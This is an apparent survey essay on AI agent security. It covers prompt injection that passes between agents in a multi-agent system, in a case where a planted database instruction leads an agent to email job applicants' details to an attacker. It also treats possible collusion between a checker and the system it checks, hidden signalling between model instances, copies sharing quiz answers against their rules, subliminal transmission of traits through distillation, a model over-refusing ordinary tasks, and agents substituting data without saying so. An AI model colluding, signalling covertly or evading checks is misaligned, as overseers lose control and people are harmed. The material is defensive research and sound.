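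A careful person might also have stopped to check some of the lost tasks. The strict list of approved payees in *aiAuthZ* lowered the share of honest tasks completed from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. An automated test usually has no user to ask, so a blocked action counts as a failure. The permission system in *Bounded Agents* reduced utility across the 949 pairs by 13.9 points in its strict setting and by 8.6 in its interactive one.

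Other tasks conflict with isolation more fundamentally. *Trident* (2026) considers an email whose contents have to determine which tools the agent calls and how many times. The planner has to read the email to do the task, but reading it gives the sender a way to take control. Every task in *AgentDyn* (2026) requires replanning and contains helpful instructions from third parties. CaMeL and other designs that depend on an initial plan lost much of their utility on it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) acknowledges that no agent could complete some of its own test tasks with safety guarantees, because they require decisions based on untrusted content that nobody can verify.

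In much ordinary work, the right sequence of actions doesn't depend on the data an agent reads. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks and found that the sequence does depend on the data in 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. These percentages imply a total of about 20 of the 97 tasks. The same is true of 15 of the 56 browser tasks used to test SPIDES. For the remaining tasks, a planner can choose the steps in advance and leave a quarantined model to read the data.

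Work on web agents makes a similar distinction. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) separates tasks that need only the trusted parts of a page, such as filtering a shop's stock for pink shirts, from those that need text written by strangers, such as reading reviews. An agent can do the first kind with the strangers' text completely hidden. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) finds that for many web tasks, the program can be finalized before the agent reads any untrusted content, even if a model has to interpret that content later.

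I find no reason to treat these shares as estimates of real demand.

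## Tests of several isolated agents joined together

The benchmark results so far come from agents that work alone. Developers often divide a large task among several agents, with one that coordinates and others that specialise in, say, a database or a mail account. In October 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, showed that the whole system is not as secure as its parts, even when every agent is a CaMeL agent with its own planner, quarantined model and interpreter.

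### Agents that call other agents

In the arrangement studied, an agent calls another agent the way it would call a calendar or a search tool. It sends a message in ordinary language and gets an answer back. The receiving agent treats the message as a request from its user. The agents form a tree in which the human user talks only to the agent at the top, and every other agent has exactly one parent that can call it.

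An agent has control-flow integrity if it always stays within a control-flow plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the descriptions of its tools. A control-flow plan is a program that fixes in advance which tools run and in what order, for every result the tools might return. A single CaMeL agent has this property because outside data can affect which of the planner's branches runs (branch steering) but can't add a branch. The definition is the same for a system of agents, where the user's request is the one given to the top agent.

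### From untrusted output to trusted instruction

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, all running GPT-5.2. The user asked the coordinator to send a colleague, Julie, a Slack message summarising all the job applicants. The coordinator planned to get the applicants' details from a database agent, summarise them, and ask a notification agent to send the summary to Julie. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address.

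Neither the database agent's planner nor the coordinator's saw the planted text, so both agents followed the same plans as they would have without it. But the coordinator's program put the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent's planner reads incoming messages because they come from the agent's user. It wrote a plan that sent Julie the summary and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

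Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Every agent followed a plan based on what it took to be its user's request. The coordinator's interpreter had recorded that the summary came from a tool, but that record was not passed on with the text to the next agent.

Securing the agents separately still stops attacks that have to redirect an agent in the middle of its task. In an attack from *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), planted text in public data leads a database agent to open a private database. With CaMeL agents, the attack failed in all five trials, but by the Wilson interval that result is compatible with a success rate as high as 43%. CaMeL's design is better evidence, because control-flow integrity prevents an added call to the private database.

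### The proof

The applicants' case is one example, but Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved a general claim. Take any tree of two or more agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted results. The system doesn't have control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it does. The proof makes two assumptions about what a user can ask for:

1. For any agent and any of its tools, some request makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
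2. For any agent and any two of its tools, some request makes the agent call one tool and then use the result in its input to the other. Child agents count as tools, and the two tools may be the same one.

Let A be the agent with the untrusted tool. Since the tree has at least two agents, A has a child or a parent.

If A has a child, then under the second assumption some request makes A call the tool and put the result in its message to the child. The child's planner then bases its plan on untrusted text.

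Suppose A has a parent P. By the first assumption, some message makes A return the untrusted result to P. By the second, some request makes P call A with that message, then call A again with a new message built from A's first answer. During the second call, A's planner reads the text that the interpreter hid from it during the first.

So two agents are enough, and an agent can fall victim to text it fetched itself. The case with a child agent doesn't need the kind of feedback loop behind McCullough's classical result, because the connection alone turns an untrusted output into a trusted input.

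The proof shows that at least one request exposes the system. It gives no estimate of how often users make such requests, or how often a planner obeys planted text that it reads.

### Which pipelines escape

Peters-Gill and colleagues call their assumptions mild, which is true for a general-purpose assistant. People often use several agents so that one can find something and another can act on it. The second assumption is more doubtful for systems built to do one job, because their developers can decide what each part may pass on. But even if the order of the agents is fixed, untrusted text can pass through all of them when each agent writes a paragraph that the next reads as its instructions.

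One solution is to never show the model the results of its actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer-service model that works this way, only picking from a fixed list of actions, such as fetching a link to the customer's last order. The results can't shape a later instruction, so the second assumption fails, but the model also can't respond to them.

Another is to restrict what comes back. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let a quarantined agent send a privileged one only numbers, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list. They built three systems this way:

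- A shopping agent never reads product reviews. The quarantined agent scores each review from 0 to 10 for support and for relevance, and the shopping agent gets the medians.
- A scheduling agent receives a list of time slots in place of the other person's emails.
- A bug-fixing agent receives the type of bug, file numbers and line numbers. A separate planner turns these into three possible repairs, and a judge that has read the original bug report returns only the number of the best one.

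No injection succeeded against any of the three systems. Strictly speaking, these systems still satisfy the second assumption, since a time slot chosen by a stranger affects what the scheduling agent does next. But if a message can contain only one of eight time slots, someone could write a plan for each slot beforehand. The stranger's email would then only select one of those plans, which control-flow integrity permits. This argument weakens as the number of possible values grows. Jacob and colleagues also cap the length of lists, which limits that number. They don't address false information, so a bug report that identifies the wrong file could still misdirect the repair.

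Developers can lose this protection at a later step. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a separate model checks each file and reports whether it is an invoice, then another model emails the invoices to the accounts department. If the second model attaches the files without reading them, a malicious file can only get itself counted as an invoice, which a real invoice could do too. If the model reads the files to write a covering note, it is exposed to whatever they contain.

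*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives up control-flow integrity and relies on policies. An agent may choose its next action after reading untrusted text, but from then on it has only the privileges of the text's source. The agents write programs in Haskell, whose type system can restrict what a program may do. A program can call another agent, which inherits its parent's restrictions. The parent can tighten those restrictions but can't relax them.

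This design should remain secure even if a sub-agent is completely hijacked, so Zhou and colleagues simulated that. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, whenever a sub-agent received planted text, their test code removed its real task and left only the attacker's. Without policies, between 16% and 42% of 735 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, no attacks succeeded on any of the four models, after a manual check of 29 runs that the benchmark had scored wrongly. The average share of tasks completed under attack fell from 73% to 44%. The same models had resisted all 105 of the benchmark's ordinary attacks even without policies.

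### multi-CaMeL

Peters-Gill and colleagues kept CaMeL's planners and changed how the agents communicate. In their design, multi-CaMeL, a call to another agent has two parts. One is a message, which the receiving planner reads. The other is a set of named values, which the receiving agent's program can use but its planner can't see. For the job applicants, the coordinator's call would look roughly like this:

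```
notification_agent(
    message   = "Send the provided summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables = {"summary": summary}
)
```

The notification agent's planner now writes its plan from the message alone. Julie may still receive the planted instruction as text in the summary, but it can't add an email to the plan.

The coordinator's planner has instructions to use the two parts this way, but the security doesn't depend on its compliance. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on tool output. It also keeps the labels on values passed to the next agent, so a policy there can still check where the values came from and who may read them.

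The argument that this restores control-flow integrity starts with the top agent, whose plan depends only on the user's request. Every message in that plan is therefore trusted, so the plans of the agents that receive them also depend only on trusted text, and the same holds at each level below. Replacing each call with the called agent's plan gives a single plan for the whole system.

The argument assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependence on a tool's output. But multi-CaMeL's interpreter extends CaMeL's, so it has the gap that Garby and colleagues found for variables that a program leaves unchanged. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry failed plans, so it avoids CaMeL's leak through repeated attempts.

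### Results with five models

To test the design, Peters-Gill and colleagues turned AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo. They divided each workplace's tools among two to four specialised agents and added a coordinator. The office suite, for instance, has separate agents for email, the calendar and files. The division made the ordinary tasks no harder on average for undefended agents. The researchers also measured utility on AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinator and four specialists answer questions about industrial equipment and a language model judges the answers. They left out 29 of its 141 tasks because the data needed for them didn't exist.

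Each cell below gives three percentages: without CaMeL, with separately secured agents, and with multi-CaMeL. The attack percentages are based on 949 cases per model.

| Model | Successful attacks | MultiAgentDojo tasks completed | AssetOpsBench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 69.1 / 53.6 / 52.6 | 88.4 / 67.0 / 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 86.6 / 73.2 / 66.0 | 87.5 / 82.1 / 79.5 |
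| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 / 0.5 / 0.0 | 78.4 / 38.1 / 24.7 | 81.2 / 64.3 / 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 76.3 / 42.3 / 26.8 | 75.9 / 55.4 / 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 27.8 / 13.4 / 7.2 | 64.3 / 20.5 / 26.8 |
| Average | 12.9 / 0.2 / 0.0 | 67.6 / 44.1 / 35.5 | 79.5 / 57.9 / 54.7 |

Securing each agent separately already stopped nearly all attacks. About nine succeeded in 4,745 cases (0.2%), all on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all by boundary laundering. None succeeded against multi-CaMeL. If multi-CaMeL made no difference, the chance of a nine-to-zero split in its favour would be about 1 in 512. The improvement is therefore probably real, although the nine cases may share tasks and so count for less than nine independent ones. The stronger evidence is that multi-CaMeL blocks the route that all nine attacks took.

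The rate itself is a poor guide to the danger. For laundering to work, the coordinator has to forward the planted text in a message, the next planner has to obey it, and that agent has to hold the right tool. The benchmark's tasks may seldom bring all this together, and an attacker who knew the system could aim for the tasks that do. Even 0.2% can matter in a busy system. *OMNI-LEAK* estimates that at one success in 500, a company of 100 people could leak sensitive data within five days. That fits one exposed request per person per day, and the chance of at least one success in 500 requests is

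1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Two of the models contribute little to the comparison. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, and an agent is hard to hijack during a task it refuses. On the tasks it didn't refuse, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of it.

The researchers also configured no policies, partly because the results would have depended on the choice. The result of zero therefore covers only attacks that need a new action. A false address in the meeting notes would pass through multi-CaMeL's named values as easily as through a single CaMeL agent, and only a policy could stop the email from going to that address.

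### What the separation costs

Securing the agents separately lowered scores on AssetOpsBench by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered them by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Better models tend to lose less, but the trend isn't steady. Fable 5 lost 20.5 points in total, while GPT-5.5 lost 8. With 112 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 6 to 9 points, which is too large to determine the size of the small additional drop from multi-CaMeL.

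The additional loss was larger on MultiAgentDojo, averaging 8.7 points. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, multi-CaMeL completed fewer than two-thirds as many tasks as separately secured agents did. I would not call that loss modest, though newer models did much better.

Most failures arose because a planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Some failures involved no attacker but still concerned what one agent tells another. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period. The coordinator continued with its plan as if it had received the data it requested.

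Blind planning can also pass a test without doing the task. In one published MultiAgentDojo run, a user asked for feedback to be sent to two people about their websites. The coordinator's planner wrote the feedback into its plan before any agent had fetched the pages, so both people received compliments unrelated to their sites. The planted instruction failed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the task as completed.

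### Keeping labels through every handover

The principle behind multi-CaMeL is that information shouldn't become more trusted merely by moving from one agent to another. This principle applies well beyond trees of CaMeL agents, but Peters-Gill and colleagues haven't proved that their method works where agents communicate as peers, share a message queue or call each other in loops. For example, if an agent has several parents and remembers earlier conversations, untrusted text from one parent's task could reach the agent's planner while it works on a task from another parent.

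Restrictions can also disappear between parts that contain no language model. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues the agent a general credential for sending mail. The mail service checks the credential and finds it valid. It could enforce the limits on content and recipient, but it never receives them, so it would deliver anything to anyone.

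Handing work from one request to the next raises the same problem. Girrens and Wang attach labels to stored results, so a later request can use a result without exposing its contents to the planner or losing its restrictions.

*SafeFlow* (2026) tracks risky content through the messages and tool calls of a group of agents. Fixed rules make the final decisions, but a language model produces some of the evidence they use, so the same events can lead to different decisions in different runs. Having conventional software assign and combine the labels avoids this variation. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that separating the influence of a model's different inputs is still a research problem, so the safe course is still to follow Denning's rule and give the model's output the combined labels of all its inputs.

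In a large system, that rule can spread restrictions to most of the work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without language models in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They generated random tasks, mostly of 20 tool calls, and divided the calls among agents. Some calls introduced sensitive data, and an agent that handled such data stayed sensitive for the rest of the task. They measured lost utility as the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran on a sensitive agent, since a policy might block those calls.

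Layouts with more direct connections did better, because data passed through fewer agents on the way. With four sensitive calls, routing everything through a central coordinator made about 5 percentage points more of the calls sensitive than the best possible layout did. But direct connections are expensive to monitor. Connecting every pair of n agents takes

n(n − 1)/2

connections, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped. No layout removed the loss entirely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems will also need safe ways to lift restrictions.

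These figures probably overstate the problem for multi-CaMeL, which labels each value separately. Its coordinator can pass on a sensitive file without its planner reading it, so the rest of the coordinator's work doesn't have to be labelled sensitive. The simulation is closer to an agent that reads and remembers everything it forwards.

Some limits can't be passed between agents as labels. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the agent delegates the task to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which they reserve a purchase before making it. Checking the record and reserving the purchase must happen in a single step, so that two agents can't both claim the same authorised purchase.

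## Arguments and experiments on coordination between separated models

Most of the tests so far involve an outsider who plants text for a model to obey. Even without an outsider, separated models might cooperate against the people who run them. Researchers debated this possibility before there was much evidence, and most of the debate was about AI far more capable than today's.

### Would very capable systems collude?

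If one AI system designs a machine and another checks the design, the check is useful only if the checker reports what it finds. The researcher Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that people can arrange AI systems so that collusion is a losing strategy, even if every system is superintelligent and none is trustworthy. He restated the case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Some systems would propose plans, others would criticise them, and humans would choose. Specialised agents would then carry out the chosen plan in steps while other systems monitored them.

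Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants |
| It works even if some refuse | It fails unless everyone joins |
| Similar systems with shared histories and goals | Different histories and opposing goals |
| Free communication | A few narrow channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that are hard to observe |
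| Everyone knows the situation | Little shared knowledge of the situation |

Drexler argues that the conditions on the right are often good engineering anyway. Competing proposals improve quality, varied critics catch more mistakes, and a fixed model that starts afresh on each problem gives more stable results. He claims only that some such arrangement can work, so an example of a group that would collude doesn't refute him. He is answering people who think that every group of sufficiently capable systems would collude.

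Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to destroy humanity by default, defended roughly that view in 2022. In his example, the designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. Without knowing what the checker wants, the designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its design, and a checker able to verify the commitment would have a reason to approve. Humans couldn't take part in such deals because they can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligent systems.

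Giving the two systems different goals would not be enough to prevent this. Suppose the designer values controlling the universe at 1 and being shut down at 0. If it joins the checker against their operators and then has an even chance of winning control, the gamble is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

so cooperation is better than being shut down. For the gamble to be worth nothing, the designer would have to value the checker's victory at −1, which means that their goals would have to be exact opposites. Yudkowsky doubted that current training methods could produce systems with exactly opposite goals. An operator could instead reward the checker for exposing the designer, but the checker would have to believe the offer and prefer it to the designer's.

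The two positions partly overlap. Yudkowsky said that human-level intelligences could not verify such commitments, and accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what anyone could do with them that would matter. Drexler replied that they could help with engineering, planning and adversarial testing, so that people could build strong defences before more dangerous systems appeared. They therefore disagree largely about whether a system good enough for this work could already make deals with its checker.

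Drexler and Yudkowsky also disagree about what goals the systems would have. Drexler describes systems that answer a question and stop, and such a system would have no use for half the universe. Yudkowsky expects training to produce systems with goals that extend beyond the current question. Drexler's conditions are meant to prevent coordination even then, but this is much easier if the systems have no lasting goals.

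Copies of one model are a difficult case for Drexler because they are as similar as systems can be. One critic objected that copies may have no reason to betray each other. Drexler agreed that designers must sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information. But he argued that copies that can't communicate can't make plans that depend on something only one of them has learned, and that they can't easily time a joint action without a shared clock.

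### Agreeing without a message

The economist Thomas Schelling asked a group of students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The booth's only advantage over thousands of other meeting places is that each person can expect the other to think of it. Schelling called such a choice a focal point.

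*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example. Two people each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if their numbers match. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They scored agreement by the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. If n players choose among k options and nⱼ of them choose option j, the score is

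k × (sum over all j of nⱼ(nⱼ − 1)) / (n(n − 1))

Random choices score about 1. If ten players face five options and split 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the score is 5 × 32/90, or about 1.8.

When told simply to pick an answer, models agreed with one another more than people did. When told to coordinate, they remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, some of which depended on cultural associations. Models from the same family agreed much more than models from different families. Longer reasoning did not help and sometimes hurt. One model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option in a shuffled list.

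Models can agree on a focal point without communicating, so even perfect isolation can't prevent it. But a focal point can't convey new information. A secret that one model learns during a task must still cross the boundary to reach the other, although shared habits could then help the other model interpret what it receives.

### Cooperation between programs that read each other

Focal points help when both sides want to match. Yudkowsky's deal is harder because each side might do better by breaking it. Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, and *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) presents a version about disk space. Two programmers each decide whether to let others use their disk. Suppose each gets 3 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, that programmer gets 0 and the other gets 4. Whatever the other does, each gains 1 by not sharing, so both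 refuse and end up with 1 instead of 3.

Tennenholtz changed the game by having each programmer submit a program that can read the other's program before deciding. Both could submit this one:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine: share
otherwise: do not share
```

The two programs' texts match, so both share and get 3. If one programmer submits anything else, the texts differ, and the other program refuses to share. The programmer who switched then gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The programs cooperate in a single encounter without exchanging messages or having any record of each other's past. Tennenholtz extended the result to games with any number of players. Suitable programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could still get if all the others tried to minimize their payoff.

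As early as 1988, Howard published a BASIC program that printed "Same Program" when given an exact copy of itself, according to a later article also called *Program equilibrium*.

A single extra space would end cooperation that depends on identical text. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's solutions "very brittle". They study programs that run the opponent's program to see what it does. These programs can respond in the same way to opponents that behave the same, even if the opponents' text differs.

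Both methods require access to the other program, which isolation may prevent. A component that can reach only its own task can't open the file that contains its partner's weights. Even if it could, it would find billions of numbers much harder to interpret than two lines of code, and it would also need to be sure that its partner was running that file.

Copies of the same model may find it easier to coordinate, because a model that knows its partner is a copy can treat its own decision as evidence of what the partner will decide. That is a reason not to tell components which model they are working with, although a capable model might guess. Yudkowsky argues that systems could coordinate without being certain of each other's code, by reasoning about probable versions of it. Drexler answers that such systems would also correctly infer that the others were unlike them and that some had the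 job of catching them, so collusion would look risky.

### Sharing against the rules

*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copies of a model would share information against instructions, partly because OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. In each game, between 2 and 128 copies took the same four-question quiz. Each copy had private notes with half of the answers, which were random numbers that no model could have learned in training. All the copies could read from and write to one shared public store, but the rules forbade them to share answers or use anyone else's. The prompt did not mention that the other participants were copies. A copy could find another's answer only if both independently chose the same place in the store, so sharing answers required a focal point.

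Tan and colleagues defined the collusion rate as the share of times a copy that lacked an answer read it from another copy and used it. Averaged over five models, this rate rose from 17% with two copies to 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13% to 93% across the models.

This seems to contradict Drexler's claim that large numbers make collusion harder, but his list has a second condition about whether collusion needs everyone. Suppose ten critics review a plan, and each would independently go along with a deception 80% of the time. The chance that all ten do so is

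0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

If ten components hold a secret and each independently keeps it 80% of the time, the chance that all ten keep it is also 11%, so the secret gets out 89% of the time. Each added holder makes a leak more likely, whereas adding critics helps when any one of them can raise the alarm. In the quiz, one holder in the right place was enough for a leak. The figure for critics is optimistic if they are copies of one model, because their errors are correlated.

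The collusion rate in groups of up to 16 copies could be predicted from how copies behaved in pairs, with a median error of 2 percentage points, by assuming that copies act independently. In groups of 32 or more, four of the five models colluded more than predicted, partly because copies responded to what others had already written. When Tan and colleagues showed pairs of copies of one model the notes left by a group of 64, the share of copies that posted an answer rose from 20% to 63%. A safety test on two copies could therefore underestimate how much a hundred would collude.

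The rule against sharing answers reduced collusion, but not reliably. Tan and colleagues tested 14 models in groups of 16 copies, with and without the rule. It lowered collusion in eight models, by 7 to 55 percentage points, left it unchanged in four and raised it in two. Even with the rule, the two most collusive models shared answers in 73% and 62% of opportunities. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 colluded in 55% of opportunities without the rule and never with it. Two newer Claude models almost never colluded, with or without the rule.

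Models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning did not collude more. Aharon and colleagues similarly found that more reasoning did not improve agreement. Neither result is evidence against Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns systems that can verify each other's commitments. Tan and colleagues also used only open models with up to 32 billion parameters in the largest groups, so the results provide little evidence about large groups of stronger models.

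Nobody asked these models to cooperate, so the results are more relevant to ordinary use than results from games in which models are asked to. But a copy that posted an answer gained nothing from it. It may have done so because of a loose attitude to rules, or a habit of writing things down, more than any plan to help other copies.

### Games in which models are asked to signal

In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) tested whether two separate instances of a model can communicate a hidden choice through ordinary text. One instance, the sender, sees two words, is told which is the target and writes a description of each. The other, the receiver, sees the words and descriptions and must name the target. The two instances share no memory and get no training for the game.

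The benchmark has 300 word pairs, divided equally among near-synonyms, abstract words and concrete words. Each pair is played twice, with the target switched, and counts as a success only if the receiver is right both times. A receiver that always prefers the first word therefore scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores

½ × ½ = 25%

Five of the seven models scored above 90% when they could signal openly, and the other two scored 80% and 69%. These scores mostly measure whether a model can follow the game's instructions, since open communication is easy. When told to avoid open signals, most models did far worse, but one did not. The type of words generally made little difference.

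Coordination was weaker between models from different families. Shirnin and Kudelya tested three models on 30 word pairs, selected because each model had already succeeded on them with another instance of itself. When the sender and receiver came from different families, success ranged from 40% to 83%, averaging 62%. The selection fixed the same-model score at 100%, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Most cross-family pairings still did much better than chance. Only the lowest result, 12 successes out of 30, was close to what guessing could produce, and guessing would do that well about one time in 20.

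Instances of the same model share habits before they first interact, but two models can also develop an understanding as they work together. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some model pairs came to convey a withheld value through repeated interaction, while accuracy fell to about chance for a receiver without that history.

Both studies gave the models a reason to coordinate. Shirnin and Kudelya told both sides about the game and asked them to cooperate, and Dineen and colleagues rewarded the pair when the receiver was right. The studies therefore measure what models can do when they are given that aim. They don't show whether models would adopt it themselves, or whether a model busy with ordinary work would notice a signal it wasn't looking for. Shirnin and Kudelya had no success in a few informal attempts with a receiver that had no warning, but they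 did not test this systematically.

The games also didn't require the models to pursue a goal against their operators over a long task, where one failed attempt could expose them. On the other hand, Shirnin and Kudelya point out that a model that recognises a test might deliberately perform below its ability, which would make the measured scores too low. A designer who treats the components as possible adversaries should plan for what they can do, even if there is no evidence yet that they would choose to do it.

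### Mixed families, fresh starts and fixed answers

Using different model families on the two sides of a boundary should make coordination harder. Tan and colleagues derived how much mixing reduces the chance that two copies make the same opening choice. Let x be the share of copies that come from the second model. Let A be the chance that two copies of the first model match, B the chance for two copies of the second, and C the chance for one of each. Compared with the weighted average of A and B, mixing lowers the chance of a match by

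x(1 − x)(A + B − 2C)

This can't be negative, because A + B − 2C equals the sum of the squared differences between the two models' probabilities for each choice. For one pair of models, A was 0.30, B was 0.64 and C was 0.054. In an even mix, the chance of a match was about 26%, compared with 47% for the weighted average of A and B.

The effect on collusion was smaller, particularly in larger groups. Equal mixes of these two models colluded less than the weighted average by 15 points with four copies, 11 with eight and 6 with 16. In a large mixed group, each model still has many of its own copies to coordinate with. This suggests that designers should assign a different model family to each side of a boundary, since mixing both families on both sides would leave copies of the same model on opposite sides.

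The protection is only partial. Some of the mixed pairs in *For Your Eyes Only* coordinated well, and Aharon and colleagues found that a small change in instructions could bring a mixed group of models up to or above human levels of agreement. The work on correlated errors found that different families also share many errors. Mixing also means that a developer can't use the best available model in every role.

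Clearing a component's history between tasks, in line with Lampson's rule for confined programs, can remove what it learned from working with other models. In one experiment, a receiver without the shared history did no better than chance, which supports this approach, at least for signals that depend on that history. However, an assistant that forgets its user's preferences is less useful, and two models may exchange many messages during a long task before their histories are cleared.

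Starting components fresh also doesn't remove the habits that copies share from training, including any traits passed from one model to another. In the quiz, pairs of copies colluded on 17% of opportunities on average, with no earlier games to learn from. Designers must also clear or separate the places where components leave notes, because a shared file can preserve history that each component has lost.

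Unlike the other two measures, fixed answer formats limit how much information each answer can carry, whatever habits or private codes the models share. Free text in the signalling games had room for far more information than the task needed. But even a yes/no answer can carry the secret in *For Your Eyes Only*, because the secret was only which of two words was the target.

A checker that may answer only "approve" or "reject" can still collude by approving a bad design, and its answer will look exactly like an honest mistake. Diverse critics are more useful against this than a narrower channel. Drexler also suggests rerunning a system from a saved state with varied inputs, to make some deceptions too risky to attempt. That works best when the operators can recognise a wrong answer or when the system behaves differently from one run to the next, since a checker that approves the same subtle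 flaw every time would pass the test.

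## What passes between components through training data and stored memory

Clearing a component's conversation history between tasks doesn't remove everything it got from other components. Developers often train one model on text that another wrote, which changes the trained model's weights permanently. Many agents also keep files that they read again days later. Most designs described so far track labels within a single request, so they cover neither route.

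### Numbers from a model that likes owls

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs, and companies use it to make cheaper models. Cloud, Le and colleagues found that it can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach, an effect called subliminal learning. *Nature* published their 2025 preprint in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

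In the main experiment, researchers told a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format, then trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about owls. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal or tree. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named its teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control.

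The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another test, a student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Transmission occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model.

In the signalling games, both models were given the task of communicating. Here, ordinary training is enough for the teacher to influence the student, with no instruction to send or look for a message, so one model can influence another without colluding.

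If the developer of the mailbox assistant trains the planner on thousands of the quarantined model's summaries, the planner is exposed to text that the interpreter kept from it during every task. Deleting every suspicious sentence before training might not remove the summaries' influence. The danger is greatest if the quarantined model has a lasting trait, as the teacher in these experiments did. The teacher had the same preference across all its examples, usually 10,000 or more, while a stranger's email would affect only a few summaries.

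Making each message smaller doesn't necessarily help. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, expected weaker transmission when they restricted the teacher to single digits, but it became stronger. By the counting rule for permitted channels, 10,000 answers of ten digits each have room for

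10,000 × 10 × log₂ 10 ≈ 332,000 bits

while picking one favourite from ten animals takes only about 3.3 bits. A limit that is strict for one answer allows a great deal over a whole training set.

### Why one small step is enough to pull a student along

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student model that start with the same weights. Suppose training moves the teacher a small distance Δ from that shared start, for example by making it like owls slightly more. The student then takes one small training step to match the teacher's outputs on inputs that can be about any topic.

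A simplified version shows why this brings the student closer to the teacher. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the outputs on those inputs. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ. If the student reduces the squared difference with a step of size η, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

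Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves towards the teacher unless the teacher's change made no difference to the teacher's outputs on these inputs. If that change was a training step towards liking owls, a small enough student step in a similar direction also increases the student's liking for owls. The calculation does not depend on what the inputs are about, so filtering them by topic can miss the effect.

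The theorem covers only one small step from a shared starting point, and real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They gave it three extra outputs with no assigned meaning, then trained a student to match only those outputs on images of random noise. The student identified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

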